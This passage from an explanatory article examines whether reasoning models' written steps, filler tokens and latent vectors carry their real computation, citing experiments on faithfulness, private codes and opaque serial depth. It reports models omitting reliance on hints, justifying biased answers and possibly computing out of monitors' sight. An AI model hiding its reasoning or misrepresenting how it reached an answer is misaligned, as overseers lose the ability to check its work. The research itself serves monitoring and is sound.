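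Their construction uses each blank to check one combination of possibilities. To test a statement about any three places in a text of n tokens, the model gets n³ blanks, one for every triple, and a further layer combines the results. Blanks also help with the order of records. In the company example, the parallel shortcut failed if A's record came first, because a position cannot read later ones. If the model gets a run of blanks as long as the text for each layer, it can do the doubling at the blanks, which come after the whole list and can read all of it.

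*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) shows that this extra width increases what a model of fixed depth can compute, although it adds no serial steps. Both papers analyse idealised networks, but Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, extend the equivalences to the softmax attention that real models use. They find that what a padded transformer can compute depends mainly on its depth and numerical precision. It takes experiments with filler tokens to find out whether trained models use such positions.

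### What the theorems leave open

A proof that some transformer can solve a problem uses hand-designed weights, and Merrill and Sabharwal point out that training may not find them. The upper bounds apply to trained models because they cover every choice of weights, but they concern a fixed network as inputs grow without limit. The four-layer model fails on the company question when the chain is long enough, but it can still answer correctly at twelve or fifteen levels. The theorems also count a problem as solved only if the model answers every input correctly, so a model that is right 95% of the time may have learned a rule of thumb that no theorem rules out.

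Some results assume that the number of intermediate tokens is fixed in advance, whereas a real model stops when it produces an end marker. Constructions in which each token records one gate or one state show only that some model could compute this way. They are not evidence that a trained model uses its written steps this way when it writes out a sum.

### Feeding vectors back

Several designs add another route from the top of the network to the bottom. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes Coconut, in which the model uses its final vector from one step directly as the input vector for the next, without choosing a token. After some number of these silent steps, it returns to writing text. The serial depth is then the number of layers times the number of silent steps. A vector can keep several possible next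 moves open where a token would commit the model to one, and the paper reports better results than written reasoning on some logic problems that require search. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a related method, CODI, which trains these vectors to resemble those of a model that writes out its steps.

Silent steps make training harder. The input to each one is unknown until the previous step has finished, so the hardware can no longer process all positions together, and the training signal has to travel back through every step in turn. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (Amos, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that aims to avoid this. The model reads its input in short chunks. After each chunk, a small module near the top of the network writes a brief thought in ordinary words, or nothing. A second module compresses the thought into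 vectors and adds them to the next chunk near the bottom of the network. The thought itself is not added to the text. Since the training data include the correct thought for every chunk, the hardware can process all chunks in parallel during training, but someone must prepare those thoughts for each task, using fixed rules or a stronger model.

They compared the methods on small Qwen models, with up to 1.5 billion weights, that they had trained for each task. Speed is relative to written reasoning:

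| Method | School mathematics | Speed | Questions combining two facts | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 60.5% | 1 | 54.8% | 1 |
| Thinking States | 42.2% | 2.7 | 54.9% | 1.2 |
| Coconut | 32.7% | 3.1 | 33.7% | 1.1 |
| Answer only | 34.1% | 5.6 | 33.5% | 1.9 |

Coconut took longer than answering directly and was no more accurate. A competing team obtained these results, though it used Coconut's published code. Neither task requires the kind of search on which Hao and colleagues reported gains. Thinking States kept the full benefit of written reasoning on the two-fact questions but less than a third of it in mathematics.

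Thinking States did much better at tracking a coin through a series of flips. Both models were trained on at most 10 flips and tested on up to 100. Thinking States got 98 per cent right, and the model with written reasoning got 12 per cent. Since guessing would give 50 per cent, that model probably often failed to produce a usable answer on long inputs. That failure would reflect its training more than the limits of written steps.

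Looped models run the same block of layers several times before producing a token, which adds depth without adding weights. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove that when the number of loops grows with a power of log n, where n is the input length, a padded transformer can solve problems thought to lie outside TC⁰, such as deciding whether two points in a network are connected. Under standard conjectures, such a model still can't solve every problem that a model writing polynomially many tokens can.

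The number of operations a model can run one after another between one readable token and the next limits how much it can work out unseen by researchers who monitor its reasoning. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) finds that this depth has grown slowly in openly published models, and that none exceeds 17,000 operations when reasoning in text. Its method gives roughly 2,800 for Gemma 3 4B, while that of Brown-Cohen and colleagues gives 6,206, so only figures from the same method are comparable.

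Developers have mostly gained depth by having models write more, but this may be changing. Unconfirmed reports suggest that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, is looped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, puts the depth of its computation within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues note that Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it, if those were shallower than GPT-4.

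They expect a much larger increase from designs such as the one in *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026), which passes vectors alongside the written tokens throughout a text. Such vectors can still be readable. Google's DiffusionGemma drafts many tokens together and revises them over several rounds, passing a vector from each round to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) concludes that the model keeps most of the transparency of written reasoning, but says this depends on details of the design, including a step that pulls the vector towards those of ordinary tokens.

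A model that feeds vectors back into itself can still be stateless, in the sense that the text determines its next prediction. Coconut's silent steps involve no random choice, so anyone with the weights, the text and the number of steps can rebuild every vector, though only one step at a time, as with a recurrent network. Thinking States comes closer to being stateful, because its thoughts influence later predictions without joining the text. If the module always writes the most probable thought, the text still determines every prediction. If it draws its thoughts at random, two runs with identical text can be in different states, and recomputing from the text cannot show which thoughts a given run had.

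## What the intermediate text of reasoning models does

A model that writes out steps can run more layers in sequence than one that answers at once, provided the steps record results that later passes use. Only experiments can show whether a trained model's steps do this. Many researchers think it is a mistake to treat the steps as an account of how the model reached its answer, even though they usually read like an ordinary explanation, with phrases such as "therefore" and "let me check". This is partly because of how developers train these models.

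### Training on the answer alone

In 2022, researchers found that language models did better on simple logic and maths problems when the prompt included worked examples or an instruction to think step by step. Since OpenAI released o1 in 2024, developers have trained reasoning models to write such steps unprompted, as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes.

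The training starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. The model receives a question whose answer a program can check, and writes some intermediate text followed by a marked answer. The program checks the answer, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make successful outputs more likely. In a common method called GRPO, the model answers each question several times. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Markovian Thinker*, give the formula. If output g earns reward R_g, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, every token in that output gets the same score:

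A_g = (R_g − μ) / σ

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so every token in the correct outputs scores about 1.7 and every token in the others about −0.6. A mistaken step therefore scores about 1.7 if the final answer is right, and a correct step scores about −0.6 if a later mistake makes the answer wrong.

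Developers reward the answer because it is easy to check. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Semantics* that there is no agreed standard for correct reasoning in English, so grading the steps requires either people to interpret the text or another model that may itself be wrong. They add that experiments by DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the R1 reasoning models, hint that rewarding correct steps might be counterproductive.

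This kind of training therefore does not directly require the text to be true or complete, as long as it helps the model reach the right answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes the process that produced the answer, and plausible if it merely convinces a reader. Pavel Izmailov, of New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine he doubts that such training encourages faithful text.

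### State over Tokens

Levy and colleagues distinguish the reasoning tokens, which the model uses to continue its computation, from the reasoning text, which is what a person gets by reading the same tokens as English. On their account, the tokens are the state of a computation that runs over many passes, and the text may not explain that computation. The person at the whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds might do several sums in their head and write down only the last result, or use abbreviations that nobody else understands, so a visitor could easily misinterpret the board.

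They make the argument more precise with the Catalan numbers, 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 and so on, which come up in many counting problems. Each one is a sum of products of the earlier ones:

42 = 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1

The written state can leave out most of the computation. For example, a function could take the Catalan numbers so far and append the next one. It needs the first five numbers to get 42, but few people would call "1, 1, 2, 5, 14" an explanation of how it got there. The sequence doesn't show which calculation the function performed. It could have used a formula that gets each Catalan number from the one before, multiplying 14 by 18 and dividing by 6. If the function computed two numbers per call and wrote down only the second, the record would be 1, 5, 42. (Levy and colleagues print 1, 2, 5 here, apparently by mistake.)

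Another version of the function writes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. At each step it subtracts 10 from every number, does the usual sum and adds 10 to the result. It works just as well, but anyone who assumes the written numbers are the actual values will be wrong about all of them. Levy and colleagues suggest that a model's "I need to reconsider this approach" might similarly encode something unrelated to reconsidering.

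The text is almost certainly incomplete, since a token holds far less information than the network computes to produce it. A more interesting question is whether the text omits things that made a large difference to the answer.

The claim about meaning establishes only that a model could use its own code, and Levy and colleagues acknowledge a reason to doubt that this is common. Language models learn from human writing, in which each sentence follows from the last according to the ordinary meanings of the words. A model with its own code would have to depart from those patterns and use some of its limited computation for encoding and decoding, as the shifted function does with its extra subtractions.

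### What the text leaves out

Most early research on faithfulness looked for influences on the answer that the text failed to mention. Jia and Mu (2026) summarise this research in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that models justified biased answers without acknowledging the bias. In 2025, Chen and colleagues reported that reasoning models mentioned their reliance on a hint less than 20 per cent of the time, and Arcuschin and colleagues found unfaithful reasoning even with prompts that were not designed to provoke it. These findings support the claim that the text can omit important causes of the answer. They provide little evidence about whether the text is in code, because a model that conceals a hint may still use "multiply by 3" to mean multiplying by 3.

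Other researchers removed parts of the text to see whether the model needed them, as Lanham and colleagues did in 2023. Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 study from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, in which 30 to 60 per cent of the steps written by open reasoning models had minimal causal impact on their answers to maths questions. The other 40 to 70 per cent did have an effect. Cutting half of the steps barely lowered performance. Some padding is to be expected when training gives every token in a successful output the same score, whether or not it contributed.

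### Mazes and meaningless search records

Valmeekam and colleagues avoided the difficulty of grading English by choosing a task in which a program can check every step. Their models had to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. The standard search algorithm A* solves such mazes by keeping a list of cells to explore and always picking the one with the lowest sum of distance travelled so far and estimated distance to the goal. It prints a cell's coordinates and both distances whenever it adds the cell to the list or finishes with it. The complete printout, or trace, serves as the reasoning text.

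The researchers trained transformers with about 380 million weights from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Some models saw only mazes and paths. Others also saw the correct A* trace before each path. A third group saw the same mazes and paths with the traces shuffled, so that each trace described a search through a different maze. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 new mazes for which each model found a valid path.

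| Training mazes | Test mazes | Path only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | Same kind | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| No loops | No loops, long corridors | 0.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| No loops | Caves | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| Random walls | Same kind | – | 56.2 | 89.1 |
| Random walls | Caves | – | 62.1 | 95.4 |

Models trained on irrelevant traces did about as well as models trained on correct ones, and sometimes much better. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the benefit of the traces does not come from what they mean to a reader.

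Levy and colleagues cite an earlier version of this work as evidence that text can mean one thing to a reader and another to a model. But the result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the tokens carry the state of the computation. In the shuffled data, the trace is unrelated to the maze, so a model that has learned from this data will write a trace that is independent of the maze it is solving. Such a trace cannot hold partial results about the maze, whether in plain notation or in code. The improvement must come from something else, perhaps extra computation that the added positions allow but the tokens don't record, or some benefit of the traces during training.

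The accuracies also don't show whether the models trained on correct traces used them. When the model trained on loop-free mazes found a valid path through a maze of the same kind, its trace was flawless 97.7 per cent of the time. In a separate experiment with 50,000 training mazes, this figure fell to 51.8 per cent on the hardest mazes, which Valmeekam and colleagues take as a sign that the model had learned the algorithm's style but not its mechanism. However, their checker rejects a trace for a single bad operation. The hardest mazes require traces of at least 4,000 tokens, or about 800 operations, so one error in every 1,200 operations would invalidate about half of them, and the model may have followed the algorithm almost all of the time.

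They then trained the models further with GRPO, using a reward that depended only on whether the final path was valid. On random-wall mazes, the accuracy of the model trained on correct traces rose from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent, while the share of valid traces fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent. On loop-free mazes, accuracy also improved, but about 98 per cent of the traces remained valid. Traces can therefore stop following a correct procedure when only the answer is rewarded, but this doesn't always happen.

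In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), the same research group argues against reading such text as thought. Subbarao Kambhampati, who leads the group, compares it to mumbling to jog one's memory, where the words hardly matter. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagrees, and told Quanta Magazine that his company's model "is reasoning like a human would". All the researchers the magazine interviewed accepted that negative findings about some reasoning tasks, especially in small open models, may not hold for the newest commercial models.

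### Changing one step

If a model computes its later steps from the numbers it has written, changing one of those numbers should change the later steps predictably. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) tested this in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, using a small Qwen model they had trained to write out long multiplication. To multiply 8,493 by 7, the model first computes 3 × 7 = 21, writes 1 and carries 2. It then computes 9 × 7 + 2 = 65, writes 5 and carries 6, and eventually reaches 59,451. When the researchers changed the first carry from 2 to 4, the second step became 9 × 7 + 4 = 67 and the model's answer became 59,471, which is the correct result with the changed carry.

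They also removed words such as "carry", leaving only numbers and symbols, and trained a model on the result. It did at least as well as a model trained on the full text, so the benefit evidently came from the numbers.

Edits did not always change the later steps as they should have, and they failed more often in multiplication than in a second task, finding the path through a grid of numbers with the largest sum. The most common cause of failure was that the model took a shortcut. When one factor was 1, for example, it copied the other and ignored the altered carry. Zhu and colleagues had trained their model on text in which every step followed from the ones before, so the experiment shows that a transformer can learn to calculate with the numbers it writes, but not that a model rewarded only for its answers will do the same.

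Jia and Mu ran a broader test on Gemma 2 9B, a general-purpose model. They took questions the model had answered correctly in at least three steps and altered one step by changing a number or operation or inserting a false statement. They then deleted everything after that step and let the model continue. The altered step led to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of cases on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, 22.3 per cent on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and 40.9 per cent on the harder puzzles of BIG-Bench Hard.

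They attribute the differences to how hard the questions are for the model. The original question is still in the text after the edit, so on an easy problem the model can work out the answer again without the altered step. On a hard problem it depends more on what it has already written. The highest figure, for the puzzles, may be inflated. Two people read a sample of the puzzle outputs that a simple rule had classed as following the altered step, and judged that the model had ignored the step in 40 per cent of them. If the same were true of all such outputs, the puzzle rate would drop to about 25 per cent, close to the rate for exam questions.

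The three rates also mix difficulty with the type of edit, since only the school maths problems had altered numbers and operations. In follow-up tests, false statements led to wrong answers in 6.5 per cent of cases on school maths. Altered numbers did so in 64.5 per cent of cases on the multi-step arithmetic in BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 18.6 to 24.2 per cent for false statements on that benchmark's arithmetic, logic and counting tasks. Jia and Mu's overall analysis attributes almost all of the variation to the task, but the type of edit seems to matter a good deal in hard calculations. This fits the multiplication results, since a wrong number does the most damage where the model needs it and cannot easily recover it.

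They also tested a 7-billion-weight model that DeepSeek had trained to reason. Altered steps led to fewer wrong answers in this model, and it seemed to correct them more often, although the number of corrections depends heavily on how the researchers instruct the separate model that sorts the outputs. An explicit correction such as "wait, the problem says 3, not 7" is evidence that the words have their usual meaning, because writing it requires comparing the number in the step with the number in the question.

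### Looking for a private code

Editing could also reveal a code. If the 5 in the ordinary Catalan sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 is changed to 6, a function that takes the numbers at face value will append 44 instead of 42. In the shifted sequence, the same edit turns 15 into 16. The function subtracts 10 from each number, applies the same formula, adds 10 back and appends 54, whereas a reader who applied the Catalan formula to the visible numbers would expect 1,024. Similarly, a model that used a code would respond to edits consistently, but not as the ordinary meaning of the text predicts.

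Neither editing experiment reports such a pattern. When an edit had an effect, the model usually carried the new number or false statement forward as written. When an edit had no effect, the model probably had another way to reach the answer, which is not evidence of a code. The swapped maze traces are not evidence of a code either, because they were unrelated to the maze.

Levy and colleagues nevertheless think real models probably use encodings far more intricate than adding ten. They cite research in which one language model passed behavioural traits to another through hidden signals in training data. That research is good evidence that text can contain signals people miss. But it did not test whether a model can read back its own coded partial results during the same calculation, which it must do to use them.

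Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, found readable solution steps in small versions of Coconut and CODI, models that might be expected to develop codes most easily because they reason in vectors and don't have to choose words. They used the logit lens to translate the vector at each reasoning step into its highest-scoring tokens, then searched these for the steps of a standard solution. They found the steps for 71 to 93 per cent of the problems that the models got right and 24 to 36 per cent of those they got wrong. The gap suggests that the search was not just finding numbers by chance.

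This is some evidence that models stay close to ordinary steps even when they are free to do otherwise. The evidence is limited because both training methods use written reasoning as a guide, which gives the models ordinary steps to imitate. On logic puzzles, the models often gave the same answer with no silent steps, so the contents of the vectors made little difference there.

A private code is therefore possible, but these experiments give no example of one. They also leave out the models that people use most. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw reasoning text, so outside researchers can't edit it and see what changes.

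### How much text is enough

If the text serves as state, the model should need only as much of it as the remaining steps require. Aghajohari and colleagues measured how much the model needs by deleting the rest, using a method called Delethink. The model writes up to a limit, such as 8,000 tokens, then starts again with a new input made up of the question, the first hundred tokens of the reasoning, which may contain a plan, and the last 4,000 tokens. It continues until it reaches the limit again.

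Only the shortened text survives the restart. The network recomputes its internal vectors from that text, so anything it had worked out at the deleted positions is lost unless it can be rebuilt from the remaining words. Apart from the question, the text carried across a restart fits into 9 kilobytes, at about 17 bits per token.

Without extra training, small DeepSeek reasoning models, with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, did about as well with these deletions as with their full text, and sometimes better, on competition maths, science questions and programming. A Qwen model with 30 billion weights had to keep 8,000 tokens to match its usual performance. Keeping half as many tokens lowered accuracy for both the DeepSeek and Qwen models. Training with the deletions reduced the number of tokens a model needed to keep. A 1.5-billion-weight model trained to work with 2,000 retained tokens did about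 as well as one with 4,000, while a version with 1,000 did worse.

On a 7 × 7 crossword, the Qwen model found about as many correct words with Delethink as without it, but on a 14 × 14 crossword, Delethink reduced the share of correct words from about 24 to 20 per cent. The larger puzzle has more entries to keep track of, and the deletions can remove words that the model has already found.

These amounts are upper limits on what the model needs, because a stretch of 4,000 tokens may contain a few important results among many repetitions. They also don't show how the model reads the text. But they fit better than the maze results with the idea that the text serves as the model's state. At a restart, only the retained text carries information forward, and on most of these tasks a few thousand tokens of it were enough to continue reasoning that ran to tens of thousands.

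### Moving a vector instead of the words

Within an uninterrupted run, later positions can also draw on the vectors computed at earlier tokens. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) investigated what those vectors contain in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*. Their main model, Llama 3.1 8B, solved 84.6 per cent of the GSM8K problems when asked for steps and 8.7 per cent when asked for the answer alone. They then used activation patching, taking the residual vector at one token and one layer from a written solution. They substituted it for the vector at the same layer and the last prompt position in the answer-only run on the same problem, then let the model continue.

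For 99.5 per cent of the problems, at least one such patch led to the right answer, including all but six of the roughly 200 problems on which the written solution had gone wrong. However, a 150-token solution offers some 2,400 combinations of token and layer, and a single success was enough. Individual patches succeeded 18 to 33 per cent of the time on average, depending on the layer. When the researchers replaced the vectors in successful patches with random ones of the same length, only 20.7 per cent still worked, so the content of the vectors matters.

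It is less clear what that content is. After a patch, the model could write up to 400 tokens. It was right 62.5 per cent of the time when it wrote a full solution, but only 10.8 per cent of the time when it gave just a final answer, which was hardly better than with no patch. Vectors from verbs worked most often (41.8 per cent), and those from numbers used in a calculation worked least often (13.2 per cent). Vectors from the first quarter of the solution did better than those from the last quarter, when the model had worked out more of the answer.

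Mehrafarin and colleagues take these results to mean that the vectors contain information for solving the problem. A simpler explanation for many of the successes is that a vector from a written solution overrides the instruction to answer immediately, and the model then solves the problem as usual, by writing out the steps. Patching in random vectors can't rule this out, but patching in vectors from the solution to a different problem could. Some vectors probably do contain the answer or something close to it. When the model had room for fewer than 25 tokens, patches from the last quarter of the solution worked best, although the researchers had to search at least 50 combinations of position and layer to get this result. Overall, the experiment is better evidence that the model needs to write out the steps than that its vectors contained a finished solution.

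### After the answer

With some models, the provider's software drops the reasoning tokens when a turn ends, so the next turn starts with only the questions and answers. Suppose a model compares three train routes, rejects two because of tight connections and recommends the third without giving its reasons. If the user then asks about one of the rejected routes, the model has to find the tight connection again. The vectors at the words of the recommendation no longer reflect the comparison either, because the network recomputes them from text that does not contain it.

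Users can't easily make up for this by pasting the reasoning back in. According to Quanta Magazine, when OpenAI released the reasoning behind a mathematical proof in 2026, the company published a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model. Such a summary may convey the argument to a person or to a model that reads it later, but it is a different sequence of tokens from the one that led to the answer.

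## Computation carried at positions whose text says nothing

When a model writes out its reasoning, later positions can attend to both the words and the vectors the network computed at them, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. To separate the two, researchers put filler tokens, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 50, between a question and its answer. The filler is the same for every question, so its text contains no information about the problem. But each filler token can attend to the question, so its vectors can contain partial results that are then available at the answer position.

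### Filler experiments from 2023 to 2026

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues found that filler did not help Claude. *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* (Sachan, 2023) found the same for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 when they were made to write something like "a b c d e" before solving a maths problem.

A year later, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that a transformer can learn to use filler. They trained a small model, with 34 million weights and four layers, on lists of short digit strings such as 05, 75, 22 and 13. The model had to decide whether any three strings add up to zero in every column, counting only the last digit of each sum. Here 75, 22 and 13 do, because both columns add up to 10. At each dot, the model can add one pair of strings in one layer and look for a matching third string in the next. At the last position, it can then check whether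 it found a match at any dot.

With dots, the model reached 100 per cent accuracy. Without them, accuracy stayed low even after five times as many training steps. But the model learned to use the dots only when its training data also included written solutions that listed sums of pairs, which could each be computed independently. Solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones were not enough. This fits the theorem that blank positions allow more parallel computation but not more sequential steps.

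Large commercial models later began to benefit from filler without any such training. According to *Reading Between the Dots*, Ryan Greenblatt found this in versions of Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Opus. On questions that chain three facts together, adding 300 filler tokens of counting raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18 to 34 per cent.

### Four tasks for two large models

Outsiders can't inspect the internal vectors of Gemini or Claude, so *Reading Between the Dots* examines two large models with published weights. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion weights and uses about 37 billion of them for each token, and Kimi K2 has a trillion and uses about 32 billion. The models answered four kinds of question:

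- One-fact addition: the age at which Mozart died, plus 93.
- Two-fact addition: the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon.
- Letter questions: the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana.
- Systems of equations: if ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79?

The prompt told the model to answer immediately and included five worked examples with the same kind of filler. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without filler and with a helpful amount of it.

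| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | 54 → 72 | – |
| Two-fact addition | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 |
| Letter questions | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| Systems of equations | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 |

Kimi K2 received an easier set of equations, so the last row can't be used to compare the two models. The researchers also tried several lengths of filler, and the smallest gains may partly result from choosing among them. With counting filler, 135 of DeepSeek V3's 1,500 answers on two-fact addition changed from wrong to right. The overall gain was only about 3 percentage points, so about 80 or 90 other answers must have changed from right to wrong.

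Dots, numbers and letters helped about equally. Scrambling the order of the numbers and letters reduced the benefit, by about 10 points on one-fact addition. Gains grew with filler length up to a point, then levelled off and declined. Filler placed before the question, where its positions can't attend to the question, gave no benefit, which suggests that a longer prompt alone is not enough.

Not every large model benefits from filler. Qwen 3, with 480 billion weights, gained 4 points on the letter questions and nothing on addition. Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, rose from 31 to 46 per cent on the equations with its written reasoning disabled. When it produced the filler itself, it rose from 29 per cent to 39 per cent with 25 dots and to 46 per cent with 25 numbers.

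### What the network computes at the dots

Filler changes which positions the answer position attends to. In DeepSeek V3, which has about 60 layers, the answer position's attention to the question without filler peaked at 15.8 per cent, at layer 40. With filler dots, the question received 3 or 4 per cent at that layer, and the dots received 13 per cent when there were 10 of them and 18 per cent when there were 100. The dots attended to the question and to earlier dots. With or without filler, most of the remaining attention went to the instructions and worked examples.

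The researchers then applied the logit lens to every dot in every layer, looking only at number tokens. On two-fact addition with 10 dots, the first atomic number appeared mainly in the first few filler positions and the second later. The first number was clearest at the label "Filler:" in front of the dots, where it was the top number in 79 per cent of the cases the model got right. The sum was clearest at the answer position, close to the last layer, at 88 per cent. The filler region therefore seems to supply the two numbers, while the network finishes the addition at the end.

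When DeepSeek V3 gave a wrong answer, it had often retrieved both atomic numbers but not added them. The lens's top two numbers across the dots were the two correct atomic numbers in 55 per cent of wrong cases and 34 per cent of right ones. The sum was among the top two in 2 per cent of wrong cases and 22 per cent of right ones. These differences are less informative than the model's failure to add two numbers it had available. The atomic numbers are easier to find in wrong cases partly because the sum isn't competing with them for the top places, and a model about to give a different answer would be expected to show little sign of the right one. On questions about capital cities, by contrast, the lens found the city less often when the model answered wrongly, so the model had probably failed to retrieve some of the names.

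Someone monitoring a model's output would learn nothing from a row of dots, so the researchers tested whether a person who doesn't know the answer could work out the calculation from the vectors. They added up the lens scores over all dots and the upper half of the layers, then gave the 50 highest-scoring tokens to another language model, which acted as a judge and did not see the question. In one case, the list included the Chinese word for boron, "Neptune", 5 and 93, which are the atomic numbers of boron and neptunium. The better of two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6, identified the intermediate values in 82 to 94 per cent of correctly answered questions, depending on the task and model.

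The judge's knowledge of chemistry accounts for part of this success. On two-fact addition with DeepSeek V3, its score fell from 82 to 36 per cent when the researchers left only the numbers on the list, and to 39 per cent when they kept the words but replaced the two correct numbers with random ones. All four tasks also have intermediate results that a single word or number can express. The method might miss a more diffuse result, such as a goal, or a calculation that somebody had trained a model to conceal.

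### Moving the cache from one question to another

The logit lens can find a number in a vector that the model never uses. To test whether the answer depends on the vectors at the dots, the researchers transplanted part of the key-value cache from one question to another. Suppose the donor question is Mozart's age at death plus 93, which makes 128, and the target question is the atomic number of silicon plus 93, which makes 107. The transplant then works as follows:

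1. Run the model on the donor question followed by 100 dots, and save the keys and values at the dots in every layer.
2. Run it on the target question followed by the same dots.
3. Replace the target's keys and values at the dots with the donor's, and leave the rest of the cache as it was.
4. Let the model compute its answer, and see how high 128 ranks among all the tokens it could write next.

Across 500 pairs of questions, the transplant raised the donor's answer from rank 96 to rank 11. The effect is modest, since a model seldom writes a token ranked eleventh. The model wrote the donor's answer in only 13 per cent of cases, or 22 per cent when it had originally answered the donor question correctly and the target question wrongly. The answer position can still attend directly to the target question, so after the transplant it has two conflicting sources. Rank 96 was also already high in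 a vocabulary of about 129,000 tokens, because most tokens are not numbers and were probably never plausible answers.

| Task for DeepSeek V3 | Pairs | Rank of donor's answer before | After | Written outright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition, 100 dots | 500 | 96 | 11 | 13% |
| Systems of equations, 100 dots | 409 | 236 | 15 | 6% |
| Two-fact addition, first number, 50 dots | 405 | 88 | 18 | 7% |
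| Two-fact addition, second number, 50 dots | 436 | 90 | about 32 | 3% |

The transplant changed the model's answers to the equations in 35 per cent of cases, usually to an answer that was neither the target's nor the donor's. But the donor's answer also rose by more than 200 places, which disruption alone would not explain.

The two-fact experiment also tested whether it matters which positions are transplanted. The questions in each pair shared one element, so the donor's cache differed only in the other element. The filler region covered 53 positions, and the first atomic number was readable with the lens at 12 of them. Transplanting only those 12 positions moved the donor's answer up 65 places, compared with 70 for the whole region. Transplanting the other 41 moved it up 12 places and never led the model to write the donor's answer.

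A transplant changes the prediction, although the text is still that of the target question. This is consistent with the claim that the text determines the next prediction, because the mixed state would never arise in a normal run, and recomputing the cache from the text would undo it. The experiment shows that the answer position relies partly on results computed at earlier positions, even though it could attend to the question directly.

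### Filler compared with written steps

In the example above, the model has to get from 51 to 102, then 81, 243 and finally 164. To compare filler with written reasoning, the researchers applied the logit lens to 500 such problems without filler, 500 with 25 dots and 500 with written steps. Without filler, the values appeared at the answer position, with earlier values in lower layers and later values in higher ones. With dots, they appeared in the same order by layer but were spread across the dots. With written steps, each value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it.

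Computation over filler therefore looks like the model's usual single pass, spread over more positions. The researchers describe this as a visual comparison on one task and do not claim that the two methods use different algorithms.

DeepSeek V3 gained most on the equations, where each value depends on the one before. This is puzzling because dots add no serial depth. Each problem also contains irrelevant variables, so the dots may have helped the model pick out the right definitions. They may also have let it do the same calculation at several positions and combine the results. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

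### Computing things before they are needed

In the example, the network could compute da = 81 as soon as it reads the definition of da, before the question shows that da matters. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two reasons why a vector at one position might be useful later. In pre-caching, the network computes something that doesn't help it predict the next token but is likely to help with later ones. With breadcrumbs, it computes only what helps with the next token, and later positions happen to benefit too. Computing "France" at "Tower" could be a breadcrumb, because it makes "in Paris" easier to predict.

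Both can result from ordinary training. Let ℓⱼ be the error in predicting the token after position j, and imagine for a moment that the network had separate weights θᵢ at each position i. In a text of n tokens, training would adjust θᵢ according to

∂ℓᵢ/∂θᵢ + ∂ℓᵢ₊₁/∂θᵢ + … + ∂ℓₙ/∂θᵢ

The first term rewards computation that helps at position i. The others reward computation that helps at later positions, which encourages pre-caching. Wu and colleagues call training without the later-position terms myopic. If a myopic model does as well as a normally trained one, breadcrumbs are enough to explain the normal model's performance. Pre-caching is "deliberate" only in the sense that training favoured a computation because it was useful later.

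To check that pre-caching can happen at all, they constructed a task that is hard to do without it. At each position n, a two-layer network received a random number xₙ. Usually it only had to repeat this number, but with probability p it had to output

sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)

The easy way is for the first layer to compute sin(10xₙ) at every position, where it is of no immediate use, so that the second layer only has to add up ten stored values. Normally trained networks evidently learned this, since a simple linear readout could recover sin(10xₙ) from the vector after the first layer. They did so even at p = 0.01, when there was a 90 per cent chance that no later position would need a given value. At p = 0.3, their error relative to p was 0.003. Myopic networks had an error of 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 for always answering zero.

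Pre-caching mattered much less in ordinary text. A GPT-2 model with 124 million weights had an average prediction error of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that couldn't read earlier positions at all had an error of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94 per cent of the benefit of context. But on multiplying four-digit by eight-digit numbers, a network of the same size reached 99 per cent accuracy with normal training and 26 per cent with myopic training.

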